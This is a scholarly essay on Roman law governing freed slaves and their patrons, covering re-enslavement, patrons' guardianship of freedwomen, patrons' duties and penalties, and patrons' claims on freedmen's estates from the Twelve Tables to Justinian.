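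Constantine went further in the early fourth century, in a law that survives in Justinian's Code (6.7.2). It let a patron re-enslave a freedman for arrogance or even a minor offense, if the patron proved it before a judge. Children born after the re-enslavement were slaves too, but those born while the parent was free stayed free. When Justinian improved freed people's status in 539, he kept re-enslavement for those who attacked or plotted against their patrons.

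### How secure was freedom?

A patron could not revoke a citizen freedman's freedom on his own authority. He had to accuse the freedman and prove the offense before a magistrate, which gave the freedman real protection. The senate's proposal of AD 56 would have given patrons far more control.

The protection depended on a fair and prompt hearing, which a freedman could not count on. Papinian considered whether a freedman accused by his patron had summoned the patron to court without permission by repeatedly asking the governor to hear the case. Papinian said he had not, but the case shows that an accused freedman could wait a long time for a decision and worry that asking for one was itself an offense.

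*The Cost of Ingratitude* argues that freedom was precarious because no fixed rule governed re-enslavement. The argument has some force for the first century, since a freedman in AD 60 could not know in advance which offenses might return him to slavery. But later freedmen were no safer under fixed rules. Commodus and Constantine each specified when a freedman could be re-enslaved, and both allowed it for conduct as common as rudeness or arrogance, so a freedman was probably less secure under Constantine's law than under Nero's vague instruction.

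No source records how many freed people became slaves again. The opponents in AD 56 said that few freedmen were guilty, but they had an obvious reason to say so. Even if convictions were rare, a patron could threaten to accuse a freedman whenever they quarreled.

### Sabinianus's freedman

Patrons could also punish a freedman without going to court. In about 107, Pliny wrote to his friend Sabinianus on behalf of a freedman who had offended Sabinianus (9.21). The freedman had come to Pliny, thrown himself at his feet and wept. Pliny believed he was sorry, but scolded him and warned that he would not plead for him again. He then asked Sabinianus to forgive the man because he was young and in tears, and because Sabinianus had once loved him.

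The appeal worked, and in *To Sabinianus* (9.24) Pliny the Younger thanks his friend for taking the freedman back into his household and favor. Pliny doesn't mention a court or specify the man's offense in either letter. As punishment, the freedman had lost his patron's affection and apparently his place in the house, which may also have been his home and livelihood.

In court, Sabinianus would have had to prove an offense and the judge would have chosen the penalty, but at home he could decide whether the freedman had wronged him and how long to stay angry. The freedman's best hope was to find someone his patron wanted to please, and he was fortunate to be able to ask Pliny, a senator. Pliny seems to have recognized this reliance on an advocate, because he advised Sabinianus to forgive his household in future even when nobody pleaded for them.

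## How did a patron's powers over freed women differ?

A man who freed a slave woman became her legal guardian as well as her patron. She needed his approval to make a will, and until AD 178 he inherited ahead of her own children if she died without one. If he agreed to her marriage, he gave up her labor while the marriage lasted. If he married her himself, she could leave him, but she could not lawfully marry anyone else without his consent.

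### The patron as guardian

An adult Roman woman who was not under the legal power of a father or husband had to have a male guardian (*tutor*). He did not manage her property, but some acts were invalid without his approval. Among these acts, Perry lists making a will, promising a dowry, formally freeing a slave, and entering the old form of marriage that put a wife under her husband's power. A woman also needed approval to sell or give away land in Italy, slaves or working animals. Arjava (2024), in *The End of Tutela Mulierum*, explains that she could dispose of money, gold and land in the provinces without it. A freedwoman who kept a shop could therefore sell her jewelry on her own, but needed her guardian's approval to sell her mule.

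A patron's guardianship of a freedwoman came from his right to inherit from her. The Twelve Tables gave him her estate if she died without a will, but did not name him as her guardian. According to Gaius, in Poste's translation, early lawyers inferred the right to guardianship from the right to inherit, because the Tables gave both rights to the male relatives of a freeborn woman.

Gaius saw little point in guardians for grown women. He thought the usual justification, that women were light-minded and easily deceived, was "rather specious than true." Many guardians approved transactions only as a formality, and the praetor often forced reluctant ones to agree.

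Patrons were an exception. Nobody could make a patron approve a will, and a magistrate could make him approve a sale or a debt only for very serious reasons. Gaius says openly that the rule protected the patron's expected inheritance, which a will could send elsewhere and debts or sales could use up.

When the patron died, the guardianship passed to his sons. A son could inherit it even if he was too young to approve anything, in which case the freedwoman could ask for a temporary guardian for a particular purpose, such as arranging a dowry. She could do the same if her patron was away and she needed to accept an inheritance, but unlike other women with absent guardians, she could not replace him permanently. Perry considers the patron's death her only complete escape, apart from the later release for mothers. Gaius mentions another, a sham sale of the woman followed by a second release,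 but the patron had to agree to it.

A freedwoman had more independence if her former owner was a woman. A patroness could not be a guardian, so the freedwoman asked a magistrate to appoint a guardian, whom the praetor could overrule. Freeborn women also gained independence when Claudius abolished guardianship by their male relatives, but he left the patron's guardianship in place.

### Who inherited from a freedwoman

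Under the Twelve Tables, children came first among the heirs only if they had been in the dead person's legal power. Women did not hold this power, so a freedwoman's patron came before her children. To leave them anything she had to make a will, and for that she needed his approval. He could refuse and wait for the whole estate, or approve a will that gave him a share. Gaius, in Poste's (1904) *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, remarks that a patron could not suffer injustice under the old law, because if he approved a will that left him out, he "had only himself to blame."

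The lex Papia Poppaea of AD 9, one of Augustus's marriage laws, released a freedwoman from her patron's guardianship if she had four children. Freeborn women needed only three. She could then make a will without him, but he was entitled to the same share as each child who survived her. With *n* surviving children, he took 1/(*n* + 1) of the estate. Gaius gives the results for four children and for none, and the others follow from the rule:

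| Children alive at her death | Patron's share | From an estate of 60,000 sesterces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One-fifth | 12,000 |
| 3 | A quarter | 15,000 |
| 2 | A third | 20,000 |
| 1 | Half | 30,000 |
| None | Everything | 60,000 |

If a freedwoman with an estate of 60,000 had borne only three children, her patron could refuse to approve her will and take the whole estate. A fourth birth freed her from his guardianship, and if all four children survived her, she could leave them 48,000. But a woman who outlived her children gained little from this, since the patron still took everything.

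Many freedwomen must have failed to qualify. Arjava estimates that a freeborn woman had usually given birth to three children by her late twenties. He assumes that a freedwoman could count only freeborn children. A woman freed at thirty who had her first freeborn child at thirty-one and another every three years would have been forty when the fourth was born. Claudius offered the same privilege to women who built merchant ships, but only the rich could afford to do so.

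In AD 178 a decree of the senate, the *senatus consultum Orphitianum*, made a woman's children her first heirs if she left no will. A patron could no longer get a freed mother's estate by refusing to approve her will. She still needed his approval to favor one child or leave something to a friend. If she had no children, he remained her heir.

Before the decree, if a patroness's freedwoman died without a will, the patroness inherited ahead of the freedwoman's children. If the freedwoman left a will, the patroness had a claim against it only if she had enough children of her own to qualify under the lex Papia, in which case she could claim half the estate.

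Arjava argues that Constantine abolished the guardianship of women between about 320 and 325. A collection of legal texts compiled at Rome around 318 still treats this guardianship as current law. In Egypt, women regularly stated in documents that they could act without a guardian because they had enough children, and these statements suddenly became rare after 325. No surviving law records the change, but the two kinds of evidence fit together well. Freedwomen probably gained the most, because by then they were the largest group that guardianship still restricted.

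### How marriage affected her labor

Hermogenian, a jurist of about AD 300, held that a male patron who consented to his freedwoman's marriage could no longer demand the labor she had promised, because she "ought to be in the service of her husband" (D. 38.1.48, trans. Perry). The same rule applied to the patron's son, grandson or great-grandson. A patroness who consented could still demand the labor, because a married woman could work for another woman without impropriety.

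Perry concludes that the jurists objected to a wife owing service to a man other than her husband, and were probably worried about her sexual honor. The rule was not meant to save her time, since a day at a patroness's house kept her from home just as long as a day at a patron's.

A freedwoman could marry without her patron's consent, but she would still owe him days of labor. If he consented, he lost his claim to that labor during the marriage. If she had two patrons and only one consented, the other kept his claim. Most jurists thought the duty revived when the marriage ended, and she still owed money for any days she had missed before the wedding.

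Suppose a freedwoman had promised her patron 200 days of work, then worked 80 and missed 10 before marrying with his consent. She owed him the value of the 10 missed days during the marriage, but he could call on her for the other 110 only if she divorced.

A patron who consented to his freedwoman's marriage lost his right to her work, and the law let him decide whether to consent. He could not prevent her release from this work when she turned fifty or reached a rank that made it improper. The legal historian Wolfgang Waldstein thinks a freedwoman usually reached such a rank by marrying a man of high status.

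A patron could withhold consent to his freedwoman's marriage, but he could not bar her from marrying altogether. A law of 18 BC released freedwomen from any oath to stay single. Under the lex Aelia Sentia, a patron who knowingly extracted such an oath lost his rights over the woman, including the right to inherit if she left no will. Jurists applied the same principle to promises to wait a set time before marrying or to choose a husband from an approved list.

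Perry thinks patrons demanded these oaths to keep the women's labor and to prevent the birth of heirs. He notes a scene in Petronius's *Satyricon* in which Trimalchio, a rich freedman, has his household accounts read aloud at dinner. The accounts include the divorce of one of his freedwomen.

### Sexual services and insults

An owner had almost unlimited sexual access to a slave woman. When Callistratus ruled that a freed prostitute did not owe her patron the same work as before (D. 38.1.38), he denied the patron any legal claim to that access. As Perry points out, the patron could still pay her as a customer or have an affair with any willing freedwoman.

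The ruling limited only what a patron could claim in court. It gave little protection to a freedwoman who lived in his house, or who needed his approval for her will and felt she could not refuse him.

The rules on insult also gave a freedwoman limited protection, mostly through her husband. She could sue her patron only for a grave insult. But an insult to a wife was also an insult to her husband, so Marcellus allowed him to sue the patron in his own name. Ulpian thought this went too far, because he saw no reason why a patron should not mildly chastise or scold a married freedwoman, as long as his language was not lewd. A husband who was also the patron's freedman could not sue at all.

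### When the patron was her husband

More than 300 surviving tombstones record marriages between freedwomen and their former owners. Senators could not marry freedwomen, but most other citizens could. Capito, consul in AD 5, is said to have ruled that a patron could not marry his freedwoman against her will. Ulpian made an exception for a patron who had freed her in order to marry her.

A woman freed for marriage under the age of thirty had particularly little choice, because she became a slave again if the marriage did not take place within six months. According to Celsus, if she had a child in the meantime, its status as slave or free remained undecided until the marriage was settled.

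A freedwoman who married her patron had no legal power to divorce him. Ulpian recognized that a statute could not keep the marriage going after she had left, because a Roman marriage lasted only while both people wished to be married (D. 24.2.11). The law instead barred her from marrying anyone else or suing for the return of her dowry as long as her patron wanted her as his wife. Capture by an enemy would have ended any other marriage, but some jurists thought a freedwoman stayed married to a captured patron because she owed him respect.

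A patron who married his freedwoman could not demand labor from her. When one such patron asked about this, the emperor Alexander Severus told him to be content that she could not lawfully marry another man without his consent.

Ulpian extended the restriction to a freedwoman who lived with her patron as his concubine, a recognized partner of lower standing than a wife. If she left against his will, she lost the right to marry. Ulpian thought it more respectable for a patron to keep his freedwoman as a concubine than to marry her.

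A patron who had freed his wife only because a trust required it did not have this power over her. Marcellus reasoned that the patron had given her only the freedom he already owed her.

A first-century altar from the Via Flaminia at Rome suggests how one of these marriages ended. Marcus Junius Euphrosynus set it up for his daughter Procula, who had died at the age of eight, and someone later scratched out the mother's name. On the back is a curse on a freedwoman called Acte, almost certainly the mother. Only her patron's account survives. According to the curse, he freed her without payment, and she followed an adulterer, took a slave girl and boy with her, and left him alone in his old age. She had left even though the law could stop her from marrying her new partner.

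### Respectability or money?

Perry argues that the jurists thought a patron deserved something in return for giving up a slave, but also wanted a freedwoman to be able to live as a respectable Roman wife. In his view, this second concern explains why they banned sexual services, lewd insults and oaths against marriage.

The ban on oaths is good evidence that lawmakers would sometimes put marriage ahead of a patron's profit, since he could lose an inheritance over it. But Augustus, who imposed it, wanted citizens to marry and have children, which was reason enough to ban such oaths without any concern for a freedwoman's honor. The rule on labor supports Perry's view better, because money cannot explain why a patroness kept the labor when a patron lost it.

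A freedwoman who married was released from labor for her patron only if the patron had agreed to the marriage. The jurists therefore did not put her standing as a wife first, or they would have released every married freedwoman from serving a male patron.

Guardianship is even harder to explain as protection for freedwomen. Gaius wrote that the patron's veto served the patron's own interest, and the veto remained when freeborn women gained more control of their property. Perry accepts this and calls it a conscious effort to protect patrons' economic interests. His argument best explains the rules on a freedwoman's body and her marriage to another man. It explains much less about her property, or about marriage to the patron himself, where the law mainly protected his control over her.

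*Gender, Manumission, and the Roman Freedwoman* (2016), a review of Perry's book of the same name, questions Perry's view that marriage was the main way a former slave woman became a respectable citizen. It points out that owners often freed nurses, and generally not for marriage.

According to the review, "patron" also came before "husband" in 87 percent of the inscriptions Perry studied, and "freedwoman" came before "wife" about as often. These couples chose to record on a tombstone that one had owned the other, though the order of the terms may have been a convention.

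## What did patrons owe in return, and how could they lose their rights?

A patron owed his freed slaves food if they fell into need, guardianship if they were children, and treatment as free people. A freed person could sue a patron for grave abuse, but no court would order a patron to provide food. If he refused, the law took away some or all of his rights as patron instead. It did the same if he made a freedman swear not to marry, prosecuted him for a capital crime or tried to enslave him again.

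### Food for a freedman in need

A patron's duty to feed his freedman dates from the lex Aelia Sentia of AD 4. According to Modestinus, a patron who did not support his freedman lost his right to everything he had imposed in return for freedom, including promised gifts and days of labor. He and his children could not inherit if the freedman left no will, and he could not override a will that passed him over, though he could still take whatever the freedman chose to leave him.

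*Augustus and Law-Making* (Tilson 1986) prints the Latin of a second extract from Modestinus, which limits this duty. The patron lost his rights only if the freedman had asked for food, and he did not have to provide it "even if he can." A rich patron could therefore refuse to feed a hungry freedman and lose his rights instead.

In the early third century an emperor increased the penalty. Marcian reports a rescript under which a patron who did not support his freedman lost the right of patronage altogether. This presumably ended the freedman's duty to support his patron and his need for permission to sue him, both of which the statute had left in place, but it still did not provide the freedman with any support.

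### Guardianship and treatment as a free person

A freed child needed a guardian until puberty. As with a freedwoman, the patron filled this role because he was the heir. A boy under fourteen could not make a will and had no children, so his guardian would inherit everything if he died. If the boy grew up and suspected his patron of mismanaging his property, he needed permission to sue and could not accuse him of fraud.

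Romans also expected a patron to give his freed slaves general support, which might include help in court. The jurists did little to enforce this. They penalized some patrons who attacked a freedman in court, but not those who failed to defend him. Ulpian held that a patron's son kept his rights even if he acted as advocate for someone who was prosecuting his father's freedman.

The law forbade patrons to treat freed people as slaves, but Perry notes that the surviving sources hardly explain what this meant. Whipping certainly counted, and a freedman could sue for it as a grave insult. This ban was the only duty of a patron that a freed person could clearly enforce by suing.

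### What each offense cost the patron

| What the patron did | What he lost | Digest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to feed a freedman in need | Labor and gifts, the estate if there was no will, and the right to override a will; later, patronage as a whole | 38.2.33; 37.14.5.1 |
| Made a freed person swear not to marry or have children | All rights, for himself and his children | 37.14.15 |
| Accused a freedman of a capital crime | The estate if there was no will, and the right to override a will | 37.14.10–11 |
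| Collected money he had demanded only to make freedom burdensome | The right to override a will | 38.1.32 |
| Claimed a freedman as his slave and lost | The right to override a will | 38.2.14 |

A patron could also lose his rights for letting down the person whose will had made him a patron. In one case, a will named a man as guardian to a child, left him a slave woman and asked him to free her. He freed her and took his legacy, but then excused himself from the guardianship. Severus and Caracalla ruled that he was still her patron but had none of the benefits.

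A patron convicted of a capital crime lost his claims on his freedmen's property, but he recovered them if he regained his civil rights. His children kept their rights even if he had committed treason.

### The oath against marriage

The ban on oaths against marriage protected freedmen as well as freedwomen. The lex Aelia Sentia punished patrons who demanded such an oath, and the earlier law of 18 BC released people who had sworn one, though the evidence for the release depends on a single word. In Scott's translation, the earlier law "permitted" the oath, which matches the Florentine manuscript of the Digest (*permittitur*). Tilson prints the corrected reading *remittitur*, meaning that the law cancelled the oath. The correction must be right, because the sentence goes on to require that the freed person want a lawful marriage, which makes sense as a condition for release from the oath but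 not for imposing it.

Paul treated a patron who allowed his freedman to swear the oath as if he had forced him to. The patron was also liable if he ordered a son in his legal power to demand the oath, but not if the son acted without his knowledge. If a freedman had two patrons and only one demanded the oath, the other took both their shares of the freedman's estate.

The jurists also judged the oath by its practical effect. An oath not to marry unlawfully was lawful, but an oath to marry only a fellow freedwoman, or only a woman the patron approved of, broke the law. A patron could make a freedwoman swear to marry him if he intended to marry her, but if he only wanted to keep her from marrying someone else, Julian treated the oath as a ban on marriage. Paul held that the statute did not apply to a castrated freedman, since it concerned only people who could have children.

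Julian held that a patron committed no offense by making a freedwoman swear not to marry while she had children below puberty, because the oath did not impose permanent widowhood. But a woman freed at thirty with a two-year-old son would have had to wait until she was forty-two, when she might have been unable to have more children. Ulpian, however, held that an oath not to marry within a set time did break the law. The two opinions are hard to reconcile, unless Julian thought the interests of the existing children justified the delay.

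### Accusing a freedman of a capital crime

A patron who tried to have his freedman killed or exiled by prosecuting him on a capital charge could not legally claim the freedman's property afterward. Labeo counted charges punishable by exile as capital, but Ulpian included them only if the exile would cost the freedman his civil rights.

The rule did not apply to a patron under twenty-five, or to one who dropped the case before judgment. A patron also kept his rights if he brought a lesser charge and the judge chose a harsher penalty. Tryphoninus thought the praetor was concerned only with false accusations, so a patron who proved his case lost nothing.

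Ulpian also excused a son who prosecuted his father's doctor, a freedman, for the father's death. Even if the charge was false, the son had acted out of affection, and he risked losing his inheritance if he left the death unavenged. But a patron who did not prosecute his freedman himself still lost his rights if he testified against him in a capital case or found someone else to accuse him.

Lawyers disagreed about whether an accusation also took away the rights of the accuser's children. Proculus thought it did, and Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus at first followed him in a ruling for a woman called Caesidia Longina. After discussing the question with the jurist Volusius Maecianus and others, the emperors changed their minds and let a grandson claim from his grandfather's freedman even though his father had accused the freedman.

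### Money and claims of slavery

A patron might demand a promise of money only to make freedom burdensome, although the praetor would not enforce such a promise. According to an extract in the Digest (44.5.2.2), the patron wanted the freedman to fear and obey him, and did not intend to collect the money. The patron lost the right to override the freedman's will only if he collected it.

The lex Aelia Sentia also forbade patrons to bind their freedmen to pay them money instead of working. A freedman could still choose to pay, and his patron could lawfully accept the money. The jurist Octavenus judged by the patron's purpose, holding that a patron who wanted only money broke the law even if the contract specified labor.

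A patron who claimed that a freedman was still his slave also risked losing the right to override the freedman's will. Ulpian applied the rule even if the patron claimed only a share in the man, or the right to use him, because either claim implied that he was a slave. The rule did not apply if the patron was resisting a slave's own claim to be free. If a patron won his case, later learned the truth and let the man stay free, he kept his rights, especially if his mistake had been reasonable.

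A patron also kept his rights if he claimed his freedman as a slave but withdrew before judgment, even after the case had formally begun. This seriously weakened the freedman's protection, because a patron could threaten him with slavery, see how strong his evidence was, and drop the claim without losing any rights over him.

### A refusal and what followed

Suppose a freedman called Felix had sworn to give his patron 200 days of labor. After 60 days he fell ill and could not earn a living. He asked his patron for food, and the patron refused. Felix could not get a court to make the patron feed him, so a friend supported him until he recovered and opened a bakery.

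The patron then called in the remaining 140 days of work, and sued when Felix did not appear. Felix could defend himself by proving that he had asked for food when he was in need and had not received it. He would then owe nothing, and the patron would lose work worth 560 sesterces, at 4 sesterces a day.

Felix later died without children, leaving 20,000 sesterces. If he had left everything to his friend, the patron could not override the will. If he had made no will, neither the patron nor the patron's children could inherit. But if Felix had forgiven his patron and named him in the will, the patron could take what Felix left him.

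The penalty took effect when the patron made a demand, so Felix did not need to sue him. This suited a man who was poor and needed permission to go to court. But Felix had to prove that he had asked for help, which might have been hard for a sick man who had begged at the door with no witnesses.

The penalty also gave the neediest freedmen the least protection. If feeding Felix cost 1 sesterce a day, the 560 sesterces of labor he owed would have paid for about a year and a half of food, so a patron who expected him to recover quickly would have done better to feed him. If Felix had owed only 20 more days of labor, it would have paid for 80 days of food. A patron lost nothing by refusing to feed an old freedman who owed no labor and had no property.

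### How mutual was the exchange?

The freedman's duty to support a poor patron was much stronger than the patron's duty to support him. A patron who abandoned his freedman lost claims that he might never have used, whereas a court could order a freedman to pay and, from the reign of Commodus, could return him to slavery if he abandoned his patron.

The rules on lawsuits further favored patrons. A patron could send an agent to accuse his freedman of ingratitude, but a freedman could not bring a similar accusation against his patron. A freedman whose patron drove him off his land by force could not use the usual court order to get it back. In one case, a freedman complained that his patroness had dishonestly obtained possession of an estate on behalf of her unborn child. The praetor would not hear him, because a freedman could not accuse his patroness of fraud.

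Tilson nevertheless thinks that the lex Aelia Sentia gave former slaves "a fair degree of protection." She also cites the historian Susan Treggiari's view that the law had come to favor freedmen by the end of the Republic and that Augustus wanted to correct this. The statute supports both views, since it punished patrons for imposing the oath and for refusing food but also let them accuse freedmen of ingratitude. Tilson's description fits the rule on the oath best, because a patron who demanded it lost all his rights over the freed person. It fits the rule on food less well, because a freedman could still starve even if his patron lost those rights.

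Perry calls the relationship exploitative but also sees it as partly reciprocal, since patrons had to respect the status they had granted and help freed people succeed as citizens. He acknowledges it may be impossible to tell how well the rules worked.

These penalties probably worked best for wealthy freedmen. A patron who hoped to inherit part of a large estate had good reason to feed its owner through an illness and to avoid prosecuting him recklessly. Wealthy freedmen were often patrons themselves, so the same man could owe support to his former owner and food to his own former slaves.

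## What could a patron claim from a dead freedman's estate?

If a freedman who was a Roman citizen died without a will and without children, his patron took everything he owned. At first a freedman could avoid this by making a will. By the end of the Republic the patron could claim half the estate despite a will, unless the freedman had children of his own. From AD 9, if a rich freedman left one or two children, the patron shared the estate with them. Separate rules covered Junian Latins and freedwomen.

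### A man with no legal relatives

When a freeborn Roman died without a will, the Twelve Tables gave his estate to the children still in his legal power. A wife who had entered his power through the old form of marriage ranked as a daughter and shared with them. If he left neither, the estate went to his nearest relative through the male line, such as a brother by the same father.

Koops explains that slavery destroyed all legal family ties, which left the former owner as the nearest thing a freedman had to a parent. A freedman could marry, have children and adopt, but his father and brothers, and any children born while he or their mother was a slave, had no right to inherit from him as relatives.

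Suppose a master freed two brothers, Eros and Hilarus, and Eros died unmarried with 240,000 sesterces and no will. The master, now his patron, would take all of it, and Hilarus would receive nothing. Eros could have provided for his brother only by naming him in a will.

### The Twelve Tables and the praetor's half

Under the Twelve Tables, a will or any heir in the freedman's power, including a wife or an adopted son, was enough to exclude the patron. Perry points out that the Tables treated a freed person's estate exactly like a freeborn citizen's and gave the patron no special privilege.

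Gaius, in Poste's translation, saw nothing wrong with a freedman's natural child inheriting instead of the patron, but he thought it hard on the patron that an adopted child or a wife could also exclude him. A freedman could adopt a friend's son just to keep the estate from his patron.

In the late Republic the praetor changed the rule through his edict. If a freedman's will left the patron less than half the estate, the patron could claim half despite the will. If there was no will, he could claim half against an adopted son, a wife in the freedman's power, or a son's wife in the son's power.

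Natural children still excluded the patron, even if their father had released them from his power or given them to another family in adoption. But children disinherited in his will did not exclude the patron. The jurist Marcellus held that any share, however small, was enough to exclude him. A freedman could therefore leave his son a twelfth and a friend the rest, and his patron would get nothing. If he disinherited the son and left everything to the friend, the patron could claim half. The patron could also claim if the son refused his share.

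A freedman could satisfy his patron's claim with a legacy or a deathbed gift instead of naming the patron as an heir. The patron had to decide whether it was enough before he accepted it, because Gaius thought it absurd to approve one part of a will and reject another. If a childless freedman with 240,000 sesterces left his patron 90,000, the patron had to refuse it to claim his half, 120,000. Ulpian let him change his mind if he had accepted in the mistaken belief that he was getting his full share. A patron who attacked the will as a forgery and lost could no longer claim his half.

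A patron could claim even from an estate with more debts than assets. Javolenus wrote that a patron might want to do so because the freedman's land contained the tombs of the patron's ancestors, or because the estate included a slave he was fond of.

### The lex Papia Poppaea of AD 9

Augustus's second marriage law gave patrons a claim against a freedman's natural children for the first time. It applied, with or without a will, when the freedman left at least 100,000 sesterces and fewer than three children. The patron took a *virilis pars*, which Abdy and Walker translate vaguely as "a proportionate share." Poste's translation, a portion equal to that of a single child, is better, and Gaius's figures confirm it. The patron took half the estate if one child survived, a third if two did, and nothing if three did.

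The threshold was high, at 100,000 sesterces, twice what one doctor paid for his freedom. For smaller estates the praetor's rules still applied, so a single natural child could exclude the patron.

This made the patron's share jump at 100,000 sesterces. A freedman with one son and 99,000 sesterces could leave him all of it, but if he had 100,000, the son received only 50,000 and the patron took the other half. Above that threshold, a freedman needed an estate of 198,000 to leave his son 99,000.

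### Justinian's reform of 531

Justinian replaced these rules with a long law in Greek (Code 6.4.4). According to Koops, editors have restored part of the text from the *Basilica*, a later Byzantine collection, but Justinian also summarized the main points in Latin.

The patron now had no claim if any child or more distant descendant of the freedman took the inheritance, however large the estate. If a freedman died childless and without a will, the patron still inherited everything. If a childless freedman made a will that left his patron out, the patron could claim a third instead of a half, and only if the estate was worth at least 100 gold pieces. His third was free of all charges, so the other heirs had to pay any legacies out of their own shares.

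Justinian treated 100 gold pieces as equal to the old 100,000 sesterces. In Augustus's time, 100,000 sesterces had been worth 1,000 gold pieces, so the new threshold was a tenth of the old one in gold. Justinian reduced the patron's share of a rich freedman's estate but applied the reduced claim to many freedmen whom Augustus would not have considered rich.

He also gave legal effect to families formed in slavery. If parents and children all became free, the children inherited from their parents and the patron's claim was suspended. The children could also inherit from one another, so a brother like Hilarus could now be an heir.

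### One estate under four sets of rules

The table shows what a male patron could claim from a freedman's estate of 240,000 sesterces, which Justinian would have counted as 240 gold pieces. In the rows with a will, the freedman leaves his patron nothing and gives each of his natural children a share.

| Law in force | Will | No child | One child | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
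| Twelve Tables | No | 240,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve Tables | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praetor's edict | No | 240,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praetor's edict | Yes | 120,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lex Papia | No | 240,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Lex Papia | Yes | 120,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Justinian | No | 240,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Justinian | Yes | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the lex Papia, a patron's share of a rich freedman's estate depended on how many children survived the freedman. If the freedman left a will and an estate of 240,000 sesterces, the patron took 120,000 whether there was one child or none. If there were two children, they shared equally with the patron and all three received 80,000. If there were three, each child still received 80,000 and the patron received nothing. A freedman who could afford a large family therefore had a strong incentive to have one.

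Before Justinian, women had weaker claims as patrons. The praetor gave a patroness no right to half of a freedman's estate against the terms of his will. The lex Papia gave her nearly the same right as a man if she had two children, or three if she was a freedwoman. A freeborn patroness with three children could also take a child's share of a rich freedman's estate. A patron's daughter needed three children to claim half against the terms of a will, a condition that did not apply to his son.

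### Gifts made to defeat the claim

A freedman could try to empty his estate before he died. The praetor gave patrons two actions against this, the Favian action if there was a will and the Calvisian action if there was not. Each let the patron recover his share of whatever the freedman had disposed of to cheat the patron.

A childless freedman with 240,000 sesterces might give a friend 100,000 to keep it from his patron, and then leave the same friend the remaining 140,000 by will. The patron could claim 70,000 of what was left and use the Favian action to recover 50,000 of the gift, for a total of 120,000, the same as if the freedman had given nothing away.

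Ulpian considered only the freedman's intention, so a friend who had accepted a gift meant to cheat the patron still had to return the patron's share, even if he had accepted it in good faith and believed the freedman was freeborn. If the freedman had sold something too cheaply to cheat his patron, the buyer could pay the difference or return the property for a refund. If he had sold it at a fair price and given the money away, the patron had to pursue whoever received it.

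Gifts that took effect at death were easier for a patron to challenge, because he did not have to prove that the freedman meant to cheat him. But he could not recover such a gift if it went to the freedman's son, since a father could leave his son as much as he liked. He could not recover a daughter's dowry either; Ulpian wrote that nobody should blame a father's affection.

These suits protected only the value of the estate. Ulpian took fraud to mean a loss of money, so he would not hear a patron who objected to the sale of a farm at a fair price because he had grown up there, because the air was healthy or because his parents were buried there. Javolenus did let a patron claim an insolvent estate for the sake of the family tombs, but he was discussing land that the freedman still owned when he died, whereas Ulpian was protecting a buyer who had paid for it.

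A determined freedman still had several ways to leave his patron with less:

- He could refuse a legacy or an inheritance. Julian held that a freedman must not reduce his estate to cheat his patron, but had no duty to increase it.
- He could spend the money. Africanus allowed no claim if the property no longer existed.
- He could be generous while he was alive. Julian accepted lifetime gifts to friends who deserved them, though not legacies to the same friends that cut into the patron's share.

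The last of these must have caused most of the arguments, since a patron and a freedman's friends would rarely have agreed on who deserved a gift. The patron had to prove that the freedman had meant to cheat him, or that the gift was a deathbed gift. A freedman's gifts were probably safe if he had helped his friends steadily for twenty years, but not if he had given away half his property in his last month.

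A freedman could also negotiate with his patron. Paul held that a gift made with the patron's consent was not fraud. According to Julian, if a patron sold his freedman a release from the labor and gifts the freedman had promised, the patron's son could no longer override the freedman's will. But when a patron's son named Sempronius wrote to the freedman Zoilus that he had full power to make a will as a reward for his loyalty, Paul replied that the letter did not give Zoilus that power. Zoilus presumably still had to leave Sempronius his share.

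### Who inherited the patron's claim

If the patron died first, his claim passed to his sons, and then to his grandsons and great-grandsons through the male line, but never to an heir from outside the family. The senator Valerius Paulinus could leave his Junian Latins to his friend Pliny, but not his claim to the estates of freedmen who were citizens.

Gaius wrote that a patron could not deprive his children of their right to inherit a freedman's estate, even by disinheriting them. But Julian denied a disinherited son the right to override a freedman's will. Both can be right if Gaius meant only the estates of freedmen who died without a will, which the son took under the Twelve Tables rather than the praetor's edict.

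Two patrons of the same freedman took equal parts of his estate, even if one had owned three-quarters of him and the other a quarter. If one patron died before the freedman, the survivor took everything and the dead patron's sons got nothing. If both had died, their sons divided the estate equally per head, so with three sons on one side and one on the other, each son received a quarter.

A father could change this division by assigning a freedman to one of his children. The senate introduced the practice under Claudius for fathers with at least two children in their power. After the father's death, the chosen son or daughter became the freedman's only patron. A father could make the assignment in his will, by letter or even by a gesture, and could cancel it just by changing his mind. If the chosen child died without children, patronage of the freedman returned to the rest of the family.

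Julian discussed a case in which a freedman had two patrons, one of whom left one son and the other two. Without an assignment, each son would have taken a third of the estate. When the second patron assigned the freedman to one of his two sons, Julian gave that son his brother's third as well as his own. From an estate of 240,000 sesterces, that son would take 160,000, his brother nothing, and the other patron's son 80,000, the same as without the assignment.

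A father might use an assignment to provide for a daughter or to reward the child who got on best with the freedman. He might also just be dividing his assets, since a childless freedman with a large fortune was worth a good deal to whoever became his patron. The surviving rules do not require a reason or mention the freedman's consent.

### Why should a patron inherit at all?

Ulpian traced the patron's share of the estate to the partnerships between patron and freedman that the edict of Rutilius had still allowed. He explained that the freedman gave after death what he or she used to give as a partner while alive (D. 38.2.1.2, following Perry's translation).

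This may well be how the praetors arrived at a half, the natural share in a partnership of two. But Ulpian was writing more than three hundred years after Rutilius, and he marks the connection as an inference with the word *videlicet*, "evidently." The comparison also fails if the freedman had a child, because the patron then lost his half under the praetor's edict, while a business partner would have kept his.

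Perry argues that the reason for the patron's claim changed. In the Twelve Tables, the patron inherited as a substitute for the relatives the freedman lacked. By the late Republic, in Perry's view, jurists increasingly thought that former owners deserved a share in their own right, as recompense for having freed a slave. The praetor's edict supports this view, because it gave patrons a claim to half the estate against a will, and a freeborn man's brother had no comparable claim. Julian's ruling on patrons who sold a release from labor also supports it, because the ruling treats the labor and the claim on the estate as parts of the same recompense.

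The patron's share of the estate was badly designed as compensation for a lost slave, because it depended on the freedman's later success and not on what he had been worth as a slave. A patron who had freed a slave worth 4,000 sesterces might collect 120,000, or nothing if the freedman died poor or had three children. Even a patron who had already received the full price of a slave's freedom probably kept his claim.

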